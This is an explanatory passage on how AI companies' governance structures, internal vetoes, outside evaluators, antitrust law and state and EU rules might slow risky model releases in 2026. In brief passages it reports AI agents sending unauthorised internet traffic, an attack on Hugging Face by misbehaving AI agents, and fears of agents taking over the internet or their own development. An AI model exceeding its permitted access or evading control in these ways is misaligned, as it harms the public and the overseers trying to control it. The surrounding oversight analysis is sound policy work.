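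### Founders who can't be outvoted

Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most at Alphabet. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. These founders don't need to own most of a company to control it, because some of their shares carry extra votes.

Investors have become used to shares with unequal voting rights. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies that listed this way since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The extra votes may not be the reason, since founders with the most promising companies are best able to insist on them.

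Hart and Zingales, the economists who proposed the theory of amoral drift, suggest unequal voting rights as one way for a founder to protect a company's social commitments. Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes and 13% of the shares. If a model would bring in $2 billion a quarter, he can delay its release by three months, and no hostile bidder or pension fund can replace him. His share of the lost sales would be $260 million, which he can probably afford.

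A founder who controls most of the votes can release a model against his directors' advice, since he can replace them. The other shareholders can't stop him, and in an ordinary corporation nobody represents the public. If he badly wants to beat a rival, he may race harder than they would like. He still needs engineers and computers, so the employees and suppliers whom *Amoral Drift* calls superstakeholders can put pressure on him as they can on any chief executive.

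Founder control makes a company's behaviour depend more on one or two people. Zuckerberg could publish Meta's best models when he thought openness was good for the company, and stop when he changed his mind. Musk's xAI likewise gave up its status as a benefit corporation.

### Do companies with guardians get better safety ratings?

The most detailed public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The best possible score is 4.3.

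| Developer | Who controls it | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, with a trust that elects directors | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | A foundation | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, which its founders control | C (2.01) | C+ | C- |
| Meta | Its founder | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | F (0.65) | D- | F |

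The other four developers, three Chinese and one French, scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

The two companies with guardians came first and second of nine. If structure were unrelated to the scores, this would happen by luck one time in 36, or one time in ten among only the five American-owned developers. Luck is possible, but the founders' motives are a likelier explanation. People worried about AI founded both companies and wanted both guardians and careful testing. They might have tested just as carefully without the guardians.

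The overall scores are also partly circular. One of the four governance indicators is the company's structure and mandate, so a company can earn a better grade for having a guardian even if the guardian never acts. The risk assessment grades mostly avoid this problem because they cover the tests a company carries out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ there, although Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation with no mission guardian.

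A company's score can also change while its structure stays the same. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, though Zuckerberg and Musk stayed in control. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some cited competitors as a reason. Because these companies have such different structures, they are probably responding to a pressure they share. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

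We would need many companies that are alike in everything else, or a few that changed only their structure, to show that structure causes caution. The nine developers also differ in their founders, budgets and national laws, so the index can't separate the effect of structure from the effects of these differences. It also grades policies, tests and disclosures rather than releases, and its evidence ends nearly four months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Future of Life Institute hopes to put reputational pressure on companies, which may lead some to improve whatever the index measures.

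### A veto over one release

A company can also keep its overall structure and change how it decides on a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where the controllers at every station answer in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. An AI company's equivalent would be a rule that no model above a stated level of danger goes on sale until a safety officer or committee agrees.

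Anthropic comes close to having an independent veto, since both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to approve a release. But the officer works for the company, and the veto provides little restraint if the chief executive can dismiss the officer for using it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, so management can't dismiss its members. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and it found no procedure at xAI linking a breached danger threshold to a deployment decision. It also urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group.

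The voting rule matters as much as who sits on the committee. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a real danger and a 5% chance of objecting to a safe model, and their mistakes are independent. If the company needs three objections to stop a release, it will let 16% of dangerous models through and stop about 0.1% of safe ones. If one objection is enough, it will let only 0.2% of dangerous models through but stop 23% of safe ones. In practice, reviewers who read the same test results will often make the same mistake, so a single veto gives less protection than in this example.

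A company that gives one person a veto over releases could afford false alarms if each veto lapsed after two weeks unless somebody justified extending it. If a safe launch has a 23% chance of being vetoed and a two-week delay costs $300 million in sales, the expected cost is about $70 million per safe launch. Only the board should be able to remove the person with the veto, and it should have to publish its reasons for doing so.

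### Written records and internal audit

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to write a decision record before it acts on any major decision. The record would make warnings harder to ignore, though it would give nobody new power. It would name who supplied the evidence, who objected and who made the decision, and include what the objectors said. It would also state whether the company could still stop or undo the decision, and somebody would later add what happened. The public would get a summary that named anyone who overrode a warning, but the objectors' names would stay confidential.

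Suppose the head of testing warns in writing that the hospital model's safeguards fail one time in ten, and the chief executive launches it anyway. If attackers then use the model, he can't say that nobody warned him. The written warning would also give shareholders much better evidence for an oversight claim, especially if it went to the board, because Delaware still lets shareholders inspect formal board papers.

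The record has to cover earlier choices too, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, because these can settle whether a model is released long before the launch meeting. A company could still defeat the record's purpose by writing down objections after it had decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after somebody objected.

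Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. An executive might keep a useful model from hospitals because nobody will blame him for attacks it could have prevented. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the executive by whether he weighed the evidence and answered the warnings, rather than by the outcome.

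They ask a laboratory to publish such a register first, which it could do without waiting for its rivals. Three of the writers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if laboratories adopt the idea.

Internal auditors would check whether the company followed its own rules. They would work to a fixed schedule, report to the board rather than the chief executive, and lose their jobs only if the board agreed. NASA offers a demanding model, in which a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts.

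Auditors can't stop a launch alone, and they often start work after it. But if they find that a company skipped expert tests on its last two models, the board can require those tests for the next one. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a commitment to outside audits and says Meta still needs a way to audit its safety framework.

### Pay and protection for people who object

Someone who may have to stop a launch shouldn't lose money by doing so. The company could pay a safety officer in cash instead of shares, with the same salary whether she approves or objects. A bonus for objecting would create the opposite bias. The executives who want the launch also shouldn't decide whether she gets promoted.

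A ban on financial stakes for employees who assess models is easy to write into a contract but harder to carry out in a company whose other employees are becoming rich. Good candidates may refuse the job, or may already own shares from an earlier one. Anthropic bans its trustees from holding financial stakes, but there is no public sign that any leading developer applies such a ban to the employees who assess its models.

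Employees also need a safe way to object to a release. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company probably can't copy this exactly. If one in a thousand employees objected to each launch, a company with 5,000 employees would face five stops every time. But the company could require a written answer to each serious warning before the launch and send both to a board committee.

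A written whistleblowing policy isn't enough on its own. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's policy to be of reasonable quality, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute also called on Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise whistleblowing policies.

Somebody also has to investigate the warnings. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed some of the unauthorised internet traffic from the company's AI agents, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the company didn't understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July. A reporting channel would have helped only if the person receiving the report had the time and skill to understand it.

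### An outsider who has to agree

An outside evaluator with a veto would be the strongest of these designs, and no leading developer has one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders access to their models and staff, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the laboratories has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything.

Under one proposal, several laboratories pay into a common fund, and an independent body uses it to employ a team inside each laboratory. The team can block a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. A disagreement goes first to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. If these steps took 5, 10 and 15 days, a dispute over the hospital model would keep it off the market for up to 30 days and cost up to about $670 million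 in sales.

The company must not be able to dismiss the evaluators or cut their funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron, whose books it approved, and both firms collapsed.

Independent evaluators may still hesitate to stop a release. Switzerland's banking regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. Evaluators would also depend on the laboratory for information, and many would have worked for a laboratory or hope to. A laboratory might leave its contract with the evaluators when a stop became too expensive, and only a legal requirement could prevent that.

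### Which pressures each design can resist

All of these designs resist pressure from shareholders better than pressure from competitors. Fried and Reiter warn that "unguarded" companies will rush to take the opportunities that a guarded one gives up. The person with the veto will then hear that holding a model back no longer protects anyone, because a rival is already selling a similar one. An outside evaluator with no interest in the company's sales can examine that argument more calmly than an executive can, but the argument will sometimes be correct.

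| Design | Against shareholder pressure | Against competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardians whom investors can't remove | Strong on paper, though staff and suppliers can still make them give way | Weak, because rivals can sell what the company withholds |
| Guardians whom investors can remove | Useful for cheap halts, weak for expensive ones | Weak, because losing customers gives investors a reason to remove them |
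| Founder control | Strong if the founder wants caution | Depends on how much the founder wants to win |
| Veto for an officer or committee | Strong if executives can't dismiss the holder | Limited: it can delay one model at one company |
| Decision record | Moderate: ignoring a warning becomes embarrassing and legally risky | Slight, though it can show that a rival's launch changed the decision |
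| Internal audit | Moderate: the board learns about broken promises | Slight, though it can reveal that the company cut tests short |
| Pay that doesn't depend on launches | Moderate: objectors don't lose money | Slight: the company still loses customers |
| Protected staff reporting | Moderate: the board hears what managers leave out | Slight, though staff can report that a rival's launch date is driving the schedule |
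| Outside evaluator's consent | Strong if the company can't dismiss the evaluator or leave the contract | Limited at one company, much stronger if rivals need the same consent |

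## Can agreements between companies or government rules remove the pressure?

A rule that binds every company can remove much of the pressure to release early, because a company can then wait without losing customers to a competitor that releases first. An agreement between companies could do the same, but US antitrust law makes agreements on release dates risky, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in changing that. The AI laws now in force mostly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them, and rarely determine whether a company may sell a model.

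One company's governance structure can't bind its rivals. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt an OpenAI model, and Anthropic's trustees can elect cautious directors, but neither has any power over Google. A customer turned away by one company can quickly buy from another.

Some people think a company can gain by stopping alone. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the situation is now so dangerous that stopping is rational for any laboratory, and that each one that stops makes it easier for the others. This is plausible for a disaster that would ruin the company too, but less convincing for the hospital-hacking model in the earlier examples, whose victims would mostly be people outside the company.

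### What the companies' employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reprints in full in *Import AI 467*. According to the statement, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The statement adds that society may need time to respond, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The employees' one request was for the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development moves.

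The statement calls for the means to arrange a slowdown later, not for one now. It concerns how fast companies develop AI rather than who may use it, so a slower pace would affect access decisions indirectly, by giving a company more time to test each model before a rival produced a better one.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list saved that day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Clark later put the number at about 1,337. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's 533 were roughly a tenth of the staff it had when it listed its shares, so this was more than a protest by a few safety researchers. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need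 to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The statement did not specify the tools. Mowshowitz discusses several ideas from the AI Futures Project, including a minimum share of computing for safety work and a requirement that companies make a safety case. He prefers the safety case but expects it to be harder to put into practice. A company could meet the computing minimum by relabeling ordinary product work as safety research, though a share of computing seems easier to measure.

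In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, who sponsored the laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on AI laboratories to immediately negotiate a common framework for pacing that third parties could verify. They didn't regard the framework as a substitute for legislation, but thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

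### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) went further and called for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly behaved AI agents could do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

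His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

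Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wasn't proposing to halt training. The first step would also help companies check that their rivals were keeping to the second.

The replies came the same day. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

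Anthropic and OpenAI have since done some of what they promised. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and put off training its next model until January. OpenAI has started a more restricted pilot with outside evaluators and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI also decided not to list its shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Staying private spares it one source of pressure to show growth.

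Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea without promising anything specific, so their endorsements are hard to enforce. Hassabis had published his own proposal in July, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes rare praise for it from rivals, including Altman and Musk. Anthropic's Jack Clark said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Companies can agree on tests much more easily than on a delay, because a delay costs all of them sales.

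The White House then offered the companies a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Better audits may well catch dangerous models, but the accord doesn't set a common pace. Each company still bears all the losses from its own delays, so the accord leaves the race much as it was.

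### Do the leaders want protection from competition?

Critics think the leading companies want to keep their lead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open source and concentrating economic power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

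These critics can find some support in Amodei's essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Suppose one company is a year ahead of a challenger, and everyone agrees to improve at the same limited rate. Two years later the leader is still a year ahead and has sold the better product throughout. A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would let the challenger catch up, so it would protect the leader much less.

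In September, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

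A company that feared a disaster might sincerely want both a law and an exemption, and accept whichever came first. With a law, legislators choose the limits and courts can review them. A broad exemption would leave that choice to the companies, which would be tempted to set limits that suited their own products.

Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Such a law could stop Anthropic's own products, which is some evidence against the accusation that the company wants regulation to keep out competitors. It could still favour large companies. If testing cost $20 million a model, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up with $100 million would spend a fifth of its money on testing one model.

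Others object to safety rules in general. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Airlines, for example, compete hard on fares while the law sets minimum standards for aircraft. But regulators know much more about what makes an aircraft crash than about what makes an AI model dangerous, so an early rule for AI is more likely to require the wrong thing.

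### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing or dividing up a market, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Lawfare considers a pause agreement to be a hard case, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

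Suppose four companies have models that can find security flaws, and they agree that none will release its model before March 1, to give hospitals time to make repairs. This would look to a court like competitors agreeing to keep a product off the market. The companies could argue that safer products are good for competition, but they couldn't defend the agreement by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, when a society of engineers said its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

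A 1969 case shows the reason for this strictness. The US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. A rule that let competitors delay technology whenever they called the delay responsible would have helped the carmakers.

Agreements about customers can be just as risky as agreements about dates. If one company took the banks and another the hospitals, they would be dividing a market, which is illegal even if both vetted every user. If all four refused to supply small security firms, those firms could claim that this was an illegal boycott. Each company may adopt the same restrictions independently.

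Companies usually run less legal risk by sharing safety information than by agreeing on what to do. A company can warn its rivals that a certain trick defeats safeguards, or describe a test that revealed a dangerous ability, and each can then decide how to respond. It shouldn't also tell them its launch dates or prices. Outside evaluators who work inside several companies shouldn't pass launch plans between them either, because that could help the companies coordinate without meeting.

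Companies hesitate to share even fairly harmless information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect attempts to copy their models. They weren't sure how much they could lawfully share, according to a press report cited by the think tank ICLE.

The September replies soon led to a lawsuit. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in California on September 18. They say the companies agreed to slow down and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

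The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and courts don't accept similar behaviour alone as proof. Executives who publicly said they agreed with Amodei's opinion hadn't necessarily promised each other anything. But even a weak case could make lawyers nervous, because successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If a slowdown reduced the value of four million subscriptions by $2 each per month for six months, the loss would be $48 million and the damages $144 million.

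The law therefore clearly allows a company to slow down alone, although doing so puts it at a disadvantage against its competitors. An agreement between companies to slow down would work much better, but the law may forbid it.

Companies have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. They had relied on guidelines the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000, but the Biden administration withdrew these at the end of its term, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts. The agencies asked in February 2026 what new guidance should contain, and the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026) moved the deadline for comments to May 21. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation fitted existing law or needed clearer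 guidance.

Federal guidance wouldn't remove all the legal uncertainty, because states can bring antitrust cases too. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that state officials rejected fixed safe harbours for sharing information and want to judge each exchange as a whole.

Companies can already cooperate lawfully in a few ways. They may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition, so the employees' statement was legally safe. Under a federal statute, courts judge joint research projects by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses if the companies have registered the project. The statute could help companies that want to run a safety laboratory together, but not companies that want to agree on a launch date. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge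 a particular plan, though its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

Mowshowitz also quotes a proposal from the policy analyst Samuel Hammond to use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow these agreements have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the section during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Hammond would use it to let AI companies share safety practices, pay for outside verification and enforce coordinated delays. This would be narrower than a general exemption, and officials could refuse terms that served only the companies. But it requires an administration that wants a slowdown, and the current one told the companies to press ahead.

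### The export order of June 2026

The US government has shown that it can quickly stop access to a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. After Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut them down for all customers. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

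An online service rarely knows the citizenship of everyone who uses an account, which would explain why an order about foreigners ended access for Americans too. The vetted organisations that had been using Mythos to repair their systems also lost access.

No company structure described earlier works as fast or as reliably as the department's order. Anthropic's trustees might need months to replace enough directors to stop a release, while the department took three days from the launch. The order also gave directors a complete legal reason to stop. If the two models together would have earned $2 billion a quarter, 18 days without them cost about $400 million in sales.

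But the order was a poor way to decide who should have a dangerous model. An engineer protecting a Canadian hospital would have lost access under it, while an American criminal could have kept access. It also covered only Anthropic's models, so competitors could go on selling theirs. A company can prepare for a rule requiring safeguards to stop 99% of attacks, but it can do little to prepare for an order about two named models, except perhaps stay on good terms with officials.

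Amazon's role complicates the case because it was Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and competitor at once. These roles don't show that it acted in bad faith, and companies ought to report flaws they find. But when a report can lead to a competitor's product being taken off the market, someone independent should first check how serious the flaw is. Otherwise developers may become reluctant to let outsiders look for flaws.

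The administration had no regular procedure to use instead. In July, Axios reported that officials publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" but privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach couldn't last. They had already improvised regulation twice because they feared cyberattacks.

### Rules for every company

A general law can set companies' obligations in advance and impose similar costs on their rivals. The main laws differ in how far they do this, in whether they cover models that a company uses only internally, and in whether they give directors a legal reason to delay a release.

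| Rule | Equal costs for rivals? | Covers purely internal models? | Legal reason to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Largely, among companies selling in the EU | Mostly not, because of an exemption for research and testing | Yes, if the model's risks lack proper assessment or safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Partly: large developers share the same duties but write their own safety plans | Yes, through planning and reporting | Yes, if release would break the company's own plan |
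| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Partly, as in California | Yes, much as in California | Yes, as in California |
| US federal law | No general testing or release rule in force | No | Only under a specific order, such as the one in June |

The EU law is the strictest of these. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, and restricting or recalling them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned $17 billion every quarter, the amount Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

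That is a large sum, but in the earlier two-company example, the penalty had to exceed $4 billion before waiting was the better choice whatever the rival did. The power to take a model off the European market may therefore deter companies more than the fine. But developers don't need permission before a launch, so the Commission might not act until attackers have already used the model. A company can also launch in the US first and in Europe later, in which case the law would delay access for Europeans without slowing the race elsewhere.

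California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on companies' own promises. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework for its most powerful models and comply with it. The developer must also publish a report before releasing a new model of this kind, tell the state about serious incidents, and regularly summarise for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The revenue threshold partly answers the complaint about start-ups, since small companies are exempt from the heaviest duties.

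SB 53 gives directors a stronger reason to delay a release than its fines alone would. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about an hour's sales for a model that earns $2 billion a quarter. But directors who knowingly let the company break the law breach their duty of loyalty. Suppose the company's framework requires outside testers to approve the hospital model's safeguards, and they haven't finished. Releasing the model before they finish would violate SB 53, so an executive who wants to wait can say that the company can't lawfully release it yet.

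A company can reduce its obligations under SB 53 by promising less, because the law lets it change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company with a strict framework takes on legal risk that competitors with vague ones avoid, and those competitors can also move faster. The law makes each company's costs more predictable, but it doesn't equalize them because it sets no minimum level of safety.

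An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have given directors a reason to delay a launch even if their company's own framework allowed it. The final act dropped the ban and closely follows California's law. Companies must report incidents faster, within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also passed a similar law.

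Congress could set one standard for the whole country but hasn't. In June, Anthropic released a legislative proposal for testing frontier models, alongside an essay in which Amodei worried that policy was at least a year behind AI's progress. In November, Amodei outlined a broader law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, measures to control the pace of frontier development, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Speed limits would fill a gap in rules about releases, which can stop a company from selling a model but don't stop it from using that model to build the next one. Hammond points out that no law explicitly forbids a company from letting that process run indefinitely.

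A federal law would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX equally, which would remove most of the pressure they put on one another, but it would not apply to developers in China. Rivals can sometimes verify limits on dangerous technology. In 1987, for example, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Training runs, however, are harder to count than missiles. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help after an accident, but it would not give companies in either country a reason to delay a release.
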